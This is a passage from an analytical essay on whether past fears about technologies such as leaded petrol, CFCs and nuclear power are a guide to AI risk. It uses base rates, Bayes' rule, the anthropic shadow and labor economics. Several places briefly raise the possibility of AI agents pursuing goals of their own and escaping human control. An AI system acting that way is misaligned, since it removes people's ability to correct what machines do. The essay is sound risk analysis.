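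In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the agency's second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm about health or the environment.

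They accepted a case as a real false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on individual journal articles only where there was no review. The entries in their list add up as follows:

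| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, so from 1977 American manufacturers had to put a warning on the label. Scientists later concluded that it does not affect people the same way. American regulators were also too reluctant to let companies sterilize food with radiation. The other two false alarms were not about technologies. In one of them, the government had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had the year before.

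In 1976, after a soldier died of a new strain of swine flu, President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. Forty million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was obviously wrong. The virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

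The study's figure of four false warnings in 88 can't be applied to warnings in general, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics of regulation had already picked out, most of them from four publications. Their list was unlikely to include warnings that nobody disputes any longer, such as Hamilton's about petrol, or fears too silly for anyone to write a book against, such as the Melbourne dentist's belief that radio thrillers ruined children's teeth.

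Their definition also leaves out many fears that were wrong. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine, so the scare counts as an "unregulated alarm". That makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but the argument from past fears is about whether the fears were correct, and the MMR scare was a false alarm. The scare also did harm, because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

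The count of four false alarms depends even more on the 32 undecided cases. It is hard to prove that something is harmless, and the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had at that time listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If all 32 were harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41 percent. If the eleven unregulated fears were also groundless, it would be 47, or just over half.

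Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their publisher, the European Environment Agency, also had a position in the dispute. Its *More or less precaution?*, in the second volume, attributes much of the opposition to precaution to vested interests. That is a reason to check Hansen and Tickner's classifications, just as Hoffman's investments are a reason to check his examples.

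The study is better evidence of how reliable lists of foolish fears are than of how often fears prove right. The people who compiled those lists were looking for warnings that had proved groundless, but in nearly a third of the cases the danger was real. The lists counted global warming, PCBs and lung cancer from second-hand smoke as false alarms.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

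Meat packers add nitrites to bacon to prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can turn into substances that cause cancer. Because a ban would have brought back the risk of botulism, the US government instead told producers in 1978 to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances. Two critics of health scares later listed the alarm over nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares of recent times.

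Most warnings predict harm only if people carry on as they are. If people act on a warning and no harm follows, the warning can look foolish afterwards, but the outcome does not show whether it was right. Acting may have prevented the harm, or the harm might not have happened anyway. Telling which requires other evidence, such as damage that began before anyone acted.

We have evidence of this kind for the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Midgley also invented, damaged it. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning to 1974. Scientists had found a hole in the layer over Antarctica by the time governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The hole showed that the danger was real, and the treaty kept the damage from becoming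 far worse. A book published in 1994 still treated ozone loss as a false alarm, which is why ozone loss is among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases.

The safety rules that biologists agreed on in 1975 at Asilomar, California, are harder to judge. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The rules were stricter for experiments the biologists thought more dangerous. The authorities later relaxed many of the rules as the experiments continued without a disaster.

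The feared epidemic didn't happen, and scientists came to believe that most of the work was safer than they had thought. They learned this partly by doing the experiments under the rules. The rules delayed their work somewhat, but the scientists could loosen them once they knew more. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down. Asilomar also doesn't fit the panic claim well, because the people who raised the alarm were the ones doing the research, and they were worried about one particular technique.

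Nuclear weapons did terrible harm in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Many people expected a later nuclear war to destroy civilization. This has not happened, but there have been near misses, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a night in 1983 when a Soviet officer correctly guessed that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such a war were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent, so our record would not be surprising. Yet the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years would be about 63 percent. The real yearly risk may be much lower, or it may have been higher in 1962 than it is now. But nobody can yet count the fear of nuclear war as a failed prediction, because the weapons still exist and the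 prediction had no deadline.

### Nuclear power and the cost of fear

Too much fear of a technology can also lead to deaths, and the usual example is nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner cite John Graham, who argued in 2004 that caution had in effect stopped Americans from building new reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, leaving the country heavily dependent on fossil fuels. Coal plants shorten people's lives through air pollution even when they are working normally, while a reactor releases dangerous amounts of radiation only if something goes badly wrong, as at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

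The number of lives that the fear cost is roughly

E × (f − n)

where E is the electricity that reactors would have supplied without the fear, f is the number of deaths per unit of electricity from the fuels that replaced them, and n is the number of deaths per unit from nuclear power, accidents included. For coal, f is almost certainly much larger than n. The dispute is mostly about E.

Hansen and Tickner think financial problems did more than fear to stop reactor construction. By September 1974, more than four years before Three Mile Island, American power companies had delayed 57 of the 191 reactors they were building or planning. Fourteen months later they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecasters had expected. On this evidence, fear explains only part of the American slowdown. Germany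 supports Graham's argument better, because after Fukushima its government decided to close working reactors that their owners had already paid to build.

Hansen and Tickner reasonably count radioactive waste and the price of nuclear electricity as further reasons for caution, but they don't weigh them against the deaths caused by smoke from coal plants, although they list air pollution in the United States among the 28 real risks. Even if fear caused only a small part of the slowdown, the number of resulting deaths could be considerable, because a coal plant runs for decades. This is an argument against assuming that caution is always the safe choice. It applies less well where the alternative to a technology is simply to wait.

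### Four kinds of case

A complete record would also have to include technologies that nobody feared:

| | Serious harm | Little or no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Feared | Leaded petrol; the power loom, for handloom weavers | Pocket calculators; saccharin; food irradiation |
| Not feared | CFCs before 1974; X-rays in their first months | Aerogel, as far as anyone knows; the paper clip |

Nuclear power could be classed as seriously harmful or not, depending on whether one compares it with coal or with no power plant at all. Nuclear weapons have already done serious harm, though the worst fear about them could still come true.

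People who argue from past fears take nearly all their examples from the top right, the feared technologies that proved harmless. To support the track-record claim, they would also have to count the feared technologies that did serious harm, in the top left, because "usually failed" is about the proportion that proved harmless. The panic claim, that people feared every important new technology, is true only if the bottom row, the technologies people did not fear, contains no important ones. But CFCs were important, and companies sold them for decades before anyone gave a clear warning about the ozone layer.

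## What can past fears tell us about a new technology?

Critics were wrong about calculators and right about leaded petrol, so a single case can support almost any view of AI. People still argue from single cases. A 2024 social media thread argued that AI would be safe because coffee had turned out to be safe, even though kings and queens had worried that coffee houses would breed revolution. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, replied in April that year that one failed fear proves almost nothing. He said the same reasoning would show that AI is a fish, because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

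The fear of coffee wasn't clearly unfounded, since Alexander thinks meetings in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. But his objection would hold even if coffee had been harmless, because everyone already knew that people sometimes worry about nothing.

Alexander also considers a more charitable reading, that people may tell the coffee story to remind listeners of other needless alarms, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people also underestimated some dangers, such as tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin, until they had done great harm. A reminder of needless alarms is useful only if they are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this. Hansen and Tickner's study of 88 alleged false alarms is a serious attempt to sort such cases, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion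 of all warnings are false.

The coffee story might also be one small piece of evidence among many, in which case its weight depends on how the speaker found it. If she had picked coffee at random from everything people have feared, the harmless outcome would be mildly informative. But if she went looking for a fear that came to nothing, the story counts for little, because she was bound to find one.

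Alexander admits that his own side argues this way too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could release it. Alexander thought this was a good warning against being sure that superhuman AI is impossible, until he noticed that it has the same form as the coffee story. Experts were wrong to call one thing impossible, so they may be wrong about another. Either story can be used to refute someone who claims to be completely certain, but few people make that claim.

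### Counting the technologies that did not end in catastrophe

A long list of cases is better evidence than coffee alone. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the track-record claim to the gravest fear about AI, human extinction. Good forecasters start with the base rate, or how often something has happened before. The base rate of human extinction is zero, so the essay argues that any estimate of the existential threat from technology should start from zero. It adds that this is only mild comfort, because the past is a limited guide to the future.

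An estimate that starts at exactly zero can never rise, however strong the later evidence, because updating a probability means multiplying it by something. A coin that has landed tails five times may still have heads on the other side. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this problem, called the rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

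(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no catastrophes, s is zero and the chance is 1/(n + 2). After 20 feared technologies and no catastrophe, the rule gives a chance of 1/22, or about 4.5 percent, that the next one causes a catastrophe. After 100, it gives 1/102, or about 1 percent. Both 20 and 100 are illustrative, because there is no agreed list of feared technologies.

To derive the rule, Laplace treats every value p of the risk, from 0 to 1, as equally likely before looking at any cases. If the risk is p, the chance of getting through n technologies without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each value of p gets that weight. Low values then count for more than high ones, and the weighted average of all the values is 1/(n + 2).

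This supports the track-record claim, but less than people might expect. If the true risk were 1 percent per technology, we would have an 82 percent chance of getting through 20 of them unharmed. If it were 5 percent, we would still have a 36 percent chance. Twenty good outcomes therefore favor the lower risk by only a little more than two to one. Under the rule, adding the coffee story as a twenty-first harmless case lowers the estimate from 4.5 percent to 4.3, and even that assumes nobody picked the case because it was harmless.

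The result also depends on which technologies one counts and how one defines "catastrophe". Someone who includes 10,000 patented kitchen gadgets can bring the estimated risk down to about one in ten thousand, though no one expected those gadgets to end the world. If "catastrophe" means human extinction, s is zero, but if it means serious and widespread harm, leaded petrol counts, and three such cases in 20 would give 4/22, or 18 percent.

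Even the starting assumption is questionable. With no cases, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, which seems implausibly high for an invention like the first wheel. A lower starting guess would give a lower answer, and the difference shrinks only as the number of cases grows.

The most important assumption in Laplace's rule is that every technology has the same unknown chance of disaster, like tosses of the same coin. A company that has sold a thousand bicycles without a fatal accident has some evidence that its next bicycle will be safe, but much less evidence about its first airplane. Selling another thousand bicycles would add little evidence about the airplane.

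### If people fear every new technology

The panic claim concerns what we learn from the fact that people are afraid. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer:

P(dangerous | feared) = P(feared | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(feared)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of new technologies are dangerous, and that people fear 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 90 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 technologies we would then get:

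| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared | 95 | 1,710 | 5.3% |
| Not feared | 5 | 190 | 2.6% |

Learning that people fear a technology raises our estimate of the risk only from 5 percent to 5.3 percent. If people are really this indiscriminate in their fears, Andreessen is right that their alarm is very weak evidence of danger.

But the risk has not fallen. If people feared every technology, it would stay at exactly 5 percent. The claim that people always panic about new technology can justify ignoring their fear as evidence, but we still have to judge the danger from other evidence. For leaded petrol, that was what physicians knew about lead, and for AI it includes tests of how AI agents behave.

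The calculation also treats all fear alike, although some experts may be better than the public at telling dangerous technologies from harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the people who build a technology call for restraint in 20 percent of dangerous cases and 5 percent of harmless ones. With the same starting risk of 5 percent, their call would raise it to about 17 percent. The biologists at Asilomar and the AI developers who asked for a slower pace in September 2026 made such calls, but nobody has counted how often builders of harmless technologies do the same. A commercial motive would make the call less informative. If Huang is right that AI companies want relief from legal liability, they might ask for restraint whether or not the danger is real.

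### Which past cases to compare AI with

A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate a new one, and the choice of class can determine the estimate. Alexander gives an example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed humanity, so the risk from a major invention seems to be about zero. But about a dozen times, one humanlike species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by his account the newer species wiped out the older each time. By that comparison, the risk from creating something more intelligent than ourselves is about 100 percent. Users of the forum LessWrong call arguing with competing reference classes "reference class tennis" and recommend against it.

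Both percentages are much less reliable than they look, because neither comparison is good. Australopithecines could not design *Homo habilis* or test it first, as people can with AI, and some of the older species may have gradually evolved into the newer ones instead of being killed off by them. The inventions since agriculture include the plough and the zip fastener, which have little in common with a system that can write software.

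A person who isn't sure where AI belongs can give some weight to each possibility. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI belongs with past technologies and carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, as Laplace's rule gives after 100 cases. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it does not belong with them, and that the risk would then be 20 percent. All four numbers are illustrative. Her total is

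0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 0.7% + 6% = 6.7%

About nine-tenths of this total comes from the possibility that AI is unlike past technologies. Finding another hundred harmless inventions would cut the 1 percent roughly in half but lower her total by only about a third of a percentage point. If someone persuaded her to be 95 percent confident that AI belongs with the older technologies, her total would fall to about 2 percent.

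So whether AI resembles the technologies on the list matters far more than how long the list is. The 20 percent also has to be based on something other than the history of harmless inventions. Andreessen, who thinks a program cannot have goals, would put it close to zero, while someone who expects AI agents to escape human control might put it well above 20. A history of inventions like the telephone will not settle their disagreement, which is about what AI systems can do and whether they can have goals.

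### Nobody survives to record an extinction

The absence of human extinctions from the historical record is also limited as evidence, because if a past technology or natural disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Historians can record plagues and wars because people survived them, but any historian will find zero past human extinctions.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes people underestimate the risk. Their example is a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving it. If 100 planets like Earth each had a 50 percent chance of such an eruption in a given period, we would expect 50 to have one and people to survive on five of those. People would also survive on the 50 planets without an eruption. Of the 55 planets where anyone is left to study the rocks, five, or one in eleven, would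 have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

The gap is larger for deadlier disasters. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in probabilities based on history for events that nobody could survive. They call the part of history that no observer could have seen the "anthropic shadow".

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he says that they have overlooked a second piece of evidence, survival itself. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations, and Jill, who lives on Mars and knows Earth's history. A fatal eruption on Earth would not have affected Jill, so she could have learned of one. She finds that there never was one and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth. The only extra thing he knows is that he is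 Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

Thomas's full answer has three parts:

1. Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare.
2. Given that life survived, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than the true chance would normally produce, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and his coauthors.
3. The two effects cancel out, so Jack should expect the true rate to be close to the one he sees in the rocks.

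The other side often uses the analogy of a fishing net. Someone who catches only large fish in a net with six-inch holes has learned nothing about the small fish in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on what else the person knows. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, humanity's survival over so many generations is evidence about the dangers it faced, even though no one could have observed humanity's extinction.

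Thomas has the stronger argument, because Jill's inference is hard to fault and Jack has the same information. Thomas admits that one step is controversial, which is how people should reason about chances that also affect how many people exist. If he is right, the absence of past extinctions is ordinary evidence, and Laplace's 1 percent can stand. If Ćirković and his coauthors are right, that absence is little or no evidence against a risk that would kill everyone, and people are left with whatever estimates they had before.

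Neither answer matters much for AI. Both sides mainly discuss natural hazards that recur over millions of years, such as eruptions and asteroids. Ćirković and his coauthors write that it is generally hard to learn about man-made dangers from deep history, and Thomas says that we have little evidence to use when a catastrophe would be of a new kind. The problem also doesn't arise for fears about jobs or schoolwork, because those harms would leave many people alive to record them.

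### Can anyone predict the effects of a new technology?

Hoffman says that pessimists were wrong about the printing press. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that everyone was wrong, because nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He says the same was true of fossil fuels and fire. In his view, people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but not its effects over decades. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many.

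Cowen acknowledges possible harms from print, including the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but leaves open how far anyone can blame the press for them. He still thinks that anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press. He thinks careful people become pessimistic about AI because destruction is easier to describe than a working future society, so the longer they speculate, the more likely disaster will seem to them.

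Cowen's history is too sweeping. Filippo de Strata foresaw the spread of heresy, and Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson foresaw the slow poisoning from leaded petrol. Cowen is more convincing about the largest effects, since neither Filippo nor anyone else in the 1470s predicted the scientific revolution.

Alexander replies that uncertainty is no reason to expect safety. He calls the mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which someone says that we have no idea what will happen and concludes that it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would have no idea what its crew wanted, but few people would find that comforting.

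Alexander considers three ways to get from Cowen's uncertainty to a low risk. The first is to say that the base rate of human extinction is very low, but nobody has a base rate for alien starships or for AI that is more intelligent than people. The second is to list a hundred things that could happen and give each a 1 percent chance. The aliens might be missionaries, or scientists, or long dead, and they kill us in only one case. But then anyone could lower the estimated risk just by thinking of more possibilities. The third is to assume that a danger is zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied whether it did.

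Alexander is less convincing when he suggests his own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. This has some of the same trouble as counting stories about aliens, because the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Extinction would get 50 percent if the choices were "extinction" and "no extinction", but a third if they were "extinction", "great wealth" and "not much change". Alexander uses the rule only for a made-up sentence that nobody knows anything about. He put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 percent, which he says he reached after a great deal of thought.

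Alexander also oversimplifies Cowen's position. Cowen expects upheaval, with large harms but larger benefits, and has helped fund AI safety research. He favors going ahead partly because he thinks American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway, so no option would keep the world as it is, and the choice is between different kinds of uncertainty. He also thinks AI could help with other existential risks, and he would rather have America lead its development than China.

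This is a fair point against anyone who compares AI with a world in which nothing goes wrong, but it doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. A passenger who has to leave a city eventually can still ask for the plane to be inspected first. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 concern the pace of development rather than whether it should happen.

Cowen is also right that a detailed forecast of AI's long-term effects deserves little confidence. If a forecast depends on five events in sequence, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole forecast has only a 33 percent chance of being right. But many different sequences of events can lead to the same outcome. Someone who sees a drunk man drive off at high speed can expect a crash without knowing where it will happen. Estimating the danger from AI requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could go badly, and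 the total can be high even if each probability is low.

Doubt about long-term forecasts also applies to hopeful ones. If nobody in 1450 could have foreseen what print would do, nobody today can be confident that AI will expand human capacity as Hoffman expects. Cowen accepts that good and bad outcomes are both uncertain, but he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, and radical agnosticism can't be his reason for expecting so.

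### When an old outcome carries over

Hamilton could foresee the harm from leaded petrol because she knew what lead does in the body. Philosophers who study analogies have come to a similar view about when one case is a good guide to another. To argue from analogy is to infer that, because two things are alike in some ways, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling which of these arguments are good.

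Counting similarities does not show how strong an analogy is. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. But he had not shown that any of these similarities was the reason for life on Earth. A similarity can even weaken an argument. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that Mars could support life. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but the ancient planet is the better candidate because cold makes life harder.

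Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, therefore required that the features two cases share be causally connected to the outcome someone wants to carry over. The new case must also not lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists once learned a great deal about heat by treating it as a fluid. The flow of a fluid depends on its total amount staying the same. When physicists discovered that this was not true of heat, the analogy no longer met Hesse's standard, however many similarities remained.

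Paul Bartha, another philosopher, has a similar test that also covers mathematics and cases where the cause is unknown. The old case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it. Benjamin Franklin's analogy between lightning and electricity passed this test in 1749, though he didn't know the cause. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He still wanted to test the prediction, writing "Let the experiment be made", but an experiment with a lightning rod is far safer than one with a technology that might kill everyone.

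An old outcome carries over to a new technology only if whatever caused it is present again. Coffee is safe to drink because of how the body deals with caffeine, which has no bearing on AI. Pupils who used calculators kept their arithmetic skills, probably in part because they were still learning to calculate on paper. That result may therefore carry over to a class in which pupils use a chatbot but still write essays of their own. It gives much less reason for confidence about a class in which the chatbot writes all the essays.

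The test has limits. Scholars often disagree about causes, as they do about why British wages rose after 1840, and if we don't know why an outcome was good, we don't know whether to expect it again. If a cause of past success is missing from AI, that success is no reason for reassurance, but AI may still go well for other reasons.

### Three causes of the good outcomes

Three conditions help explain why the press, the power loom and the calculator did more good than harm in the long run. This is a judgment based on a small number of cases, and other things mattered too, including luck. But the conditions are specific enough to check. If AI meets them, it is more likely to belong with the past technologies in the example above, so the 70 percent should rise, and if it doesn't, that figure should fall.

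Past machines did a limited range of tasks. A power loom could weave cloth but could not repair itself or keep the mill's accounts, so there was still work for people, though often not for the weavers it replaced. A calculator multiplies, but someone still has to work out what to multiply. This limit matters most for fears about jobs and skills, and for the claim that technology expands human capacity, which becomes doubtful if a machine can do both the old work and the new.

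People also decided what the technology did. A press printed whatever the printer had set in type, including bad editions of Ovid. When Venetians disliked the results, they could regulate the printers. Human control did not guarantee good outcomes, since people also chose to put lead in petrol and to fight the wars of religion. But it meant that changing people's decisions was enough to change what the machines did. That might no longer be true if AI agents pursue goals of their own, as some people fear.

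Finally, people survived their mistakes and could correct them. Printers replaced bad editions with better ones. Governments cut the production of CFCs after scientists found the damage to the ozone layer. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for many decades, but people were still able to study the harm and ban it. Hoffman's iterative deployment depends on this condition, because releasing something and fixing it later works only if people survive the release. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception among the older technologies. Survivors rebuilt Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a large nuclear war might leave too few people, or too little of civilization, to learn from the mistake.

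## Does AI's generality make it a replacement for people?

AI systems can do a much wider range of tasks than a power loom or a calculator. The same system can translate a contract, write a computer program and answer a customer's complaint, so a worker displaced by AI might find that it can also do the work in whatever occupation she tries next. Defenders of AI can reply that other inventions also spread into nearly every trade, and that people were better off for it.

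Economists call inventions of this kind general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as examples and gave three defining features: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it makes research in those industries more productive. For example, developing an electric washing machine became worthwhile once homes had electricity. Computers may qualify too. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the spread of computers with that of electricity and concluded that the two eras were similar, though Gordon had argued that information technology did not measure up to electricity.

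Printing fits the definition reasonably well. Merchants, preachers and mathematicians all used it, books became much cheaper, and scholars could build on one another's work more easily. If "general" means only that an invention spreads through the economy and prompts further inventions, AI's generality is a reason to compare it with print and electricity.

### Useful in many jobs, or able to do them?

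Electricity is useful in almost every job, but it can't do any of them by itself. People have to build a separate machine for each task, and for most of the twentieth century they also had to operate it. Electricity therefore has a very wide range of uses but no ability to carry out a task without a person. A power loom has some of that ability, but only for weaving.

AI systems can do a wide range of work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals almost half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Developers have released more capable systems since then. In software, the newest agents work alone on an assigned task until they finish it.

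A chatbot cannot lift a patient out of bed, so most researchers rate home health aides among the workers AI affects least. Tests built on set tasks leave out much of what a job involves, such as finding out what the customer wants. If a system does as well as a professional only half the time, someone still has to check its work to find out which results are good enough.

A loom's design permanently limited what it could do, so it could never compete with a weaver's daughter for a job as a telegraph operator. A new version of an AI system, however, can often do things the last one could not, without anyone building a separate machine for them. An AI system that could learn most kinds of office work might compete for a new kind of office job as soon as the job existed.

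### The horse comparison

In September 2015 the economist Brad DeLong replied to Mokyr and colleagues, who doubted that machines would cause permanent mass unemployment. He wrote in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* that he wished they had discussed "peak horse", the time when the United States had the most horses, which he placed in the 1910s.

DeLong noticed that the usual reassurance, that customers spend what they save on cheaper goods and so create new work, would apply just as well to horses. A century ago, someone could have used it to argue that there would always be enough work for a horse to cover the cost of its oats.

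For a long time, better harnesses, ploughs and carriages made horses more useful. Once engines could pull the ploughs and carriages, an extra horse was often not worth its feed and care. Horses were as strong and clever as before, and the rest of the economy was growing, but people no longer needed most of them.

DeLong also had an explanation for why this had not happened to people. Earlier machines replaced muscles and fingers, but they all needed something to guide them, and nothing could do that nearly as well as a human brain. He feared that computers were beginning to take over this work, which would leave people with only "our smiles" and whatever brainwork computers could not yet do.

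His comparison of workers to horses shows that no law of economics guarantees people well-paid work, but not that they are about to lose it. People kept horses mostly to pull and carry things, so engines had to do only a few jobs to replace them. To replace people in the same way, machines would have to do nearly everything that people pay each other to do.

People also differ from horses in that they can own property, which might protect them. Many workers have savings or a pension fund that would gain if AI companies became very profitable. But DeLong was worried about people "who do not own property", and many families have little to live on except their pay.

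People can also vote to tax the owners of AI and support everyone else. A translator today therefore has a better chance of getting help than the handloom weavers had, though that depends on whether other voters agree with her and whether the profits are in a country that can tax them.

Customers also often want a person. Parents may prefer a human teacher even if a machine explains fractions equally well. Some evidence suggests that jobs of this kind are holding up. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks American payrolls, employment of home health aides has recently grown fastest among 22-to-25-year-olds. But that may be only because no machine can do the physical part of the work, so we can't yet tell how many patients would pay extra for a human aide. A preference for people could also support few jobs, just as riding for pleasure uses far fewer horses than transport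 once did.

Property and votes could protect people's incomes even if no one had a reason to hire them. That outcome might be compatible with the capacity claim, since a person with a secure income and a helpful AI system could learn and make a great deal. But workers have often gained influence because their employers needed them, and people who live on dividends or state payments can't go on strike.

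### What an hour of work is worth

Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour and translates six pages an hour. Suppose also that an AI system translates 60 pages in an hour of computing, which costs $20. The AI can do her hour's work in six minutes, for $2. If its translations are as good as hers, no employer needs to pay her more than $2 an hour. A minimum wage would not help her, because the employer could use the AI instead.

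Economists sometimes answer that she will still have work because of comparative advantage, which means that she is less far behind the machine at some tasks than at others. Suppose the same hour of computing could instead check ten building plans, for which customers pay $2 each, while she would need ten hours to check one. The machine is then a hundred times as fast as she is at checking plans but only ten times as fast at translating, so her comparative advantage is in translating. If she translates for an hour, she frees six minutes of computing, enough to check one more plan and earn $2. An employer therefore gains by hiring her at any hourly wage below $2.

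This reasoning is correct, but it guarantees her only some work, not a wage she can live on. She may not get even that work if finding her, sending her the text and correcting her mistakes costs the employer more than $2. How well she can live also depends on what $2 will buy. DeLong hoped that machines would lower the prices of goods faster than they lowered the value of an ordinary worker's labor. Food and clothes might become very cheap, but machines can't make more land, so her rent might not fall.

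Scarce computing could help her more. The most an employer will pay her, w, is

w = m × r

where m is the number of hours of computing it takes to do an hour of her work, and r is what an hour of computing costs. In the example, m is 0.1 and r is $20. If someone finds a way to use computing to design drugs, and this earns $500 an hour, r rises to $500. Her hour's work would then take up $50 worth of computing, and an employer might pay her more than the $30 she earns today.

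In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common metaphor in which very capable AI systems are to people as people are to ants. Some argue that such systems would still gain from trading with us, because any time they spent doing work that people can do would be time taken from something more valuable.

But a high price for computing gives companies a reason to build more data centers, which lowers r, and to make their software more efficient, which lowers m. If the software needed a tenth as much computing to do her work, her $50 would fall to $5. So whether scarcity protects wages depends on how fast demand for computing grows compared with the supply of chips and electricity, and on how quickly the software improves. Nobody knows how these will change over the next ten years, let alone in the long run.

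*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would eventually stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. As computing becomes more plentiful, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because the computing is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated".

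In the long run, wages in this model approach the value of the computing that could do the same work, which is the w of the example. Total output becomes a straight-line function of computing and labor. A simplified version is

Y = a × (C + hL)

where Y is output, C is the amount of computing, L is the number of workers, h is the computing needed to replace one worker, and a is the output from one unit of computing. Each worker earns a × h, so labor's share of all income is

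hL / (C + hL)

Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of computing. Workers receive half of all income if the economy has 100 units, and 1 percent if it has 9,900. Their wages are the same in both cases, but the second economy is fifty times as large, and nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of the computing.

In the simplified formula, adding computing does not raise a worker's pay. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe this in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, as growth decoupled from human labor. In Britain after 1840, by contrast, wages rose along with output.

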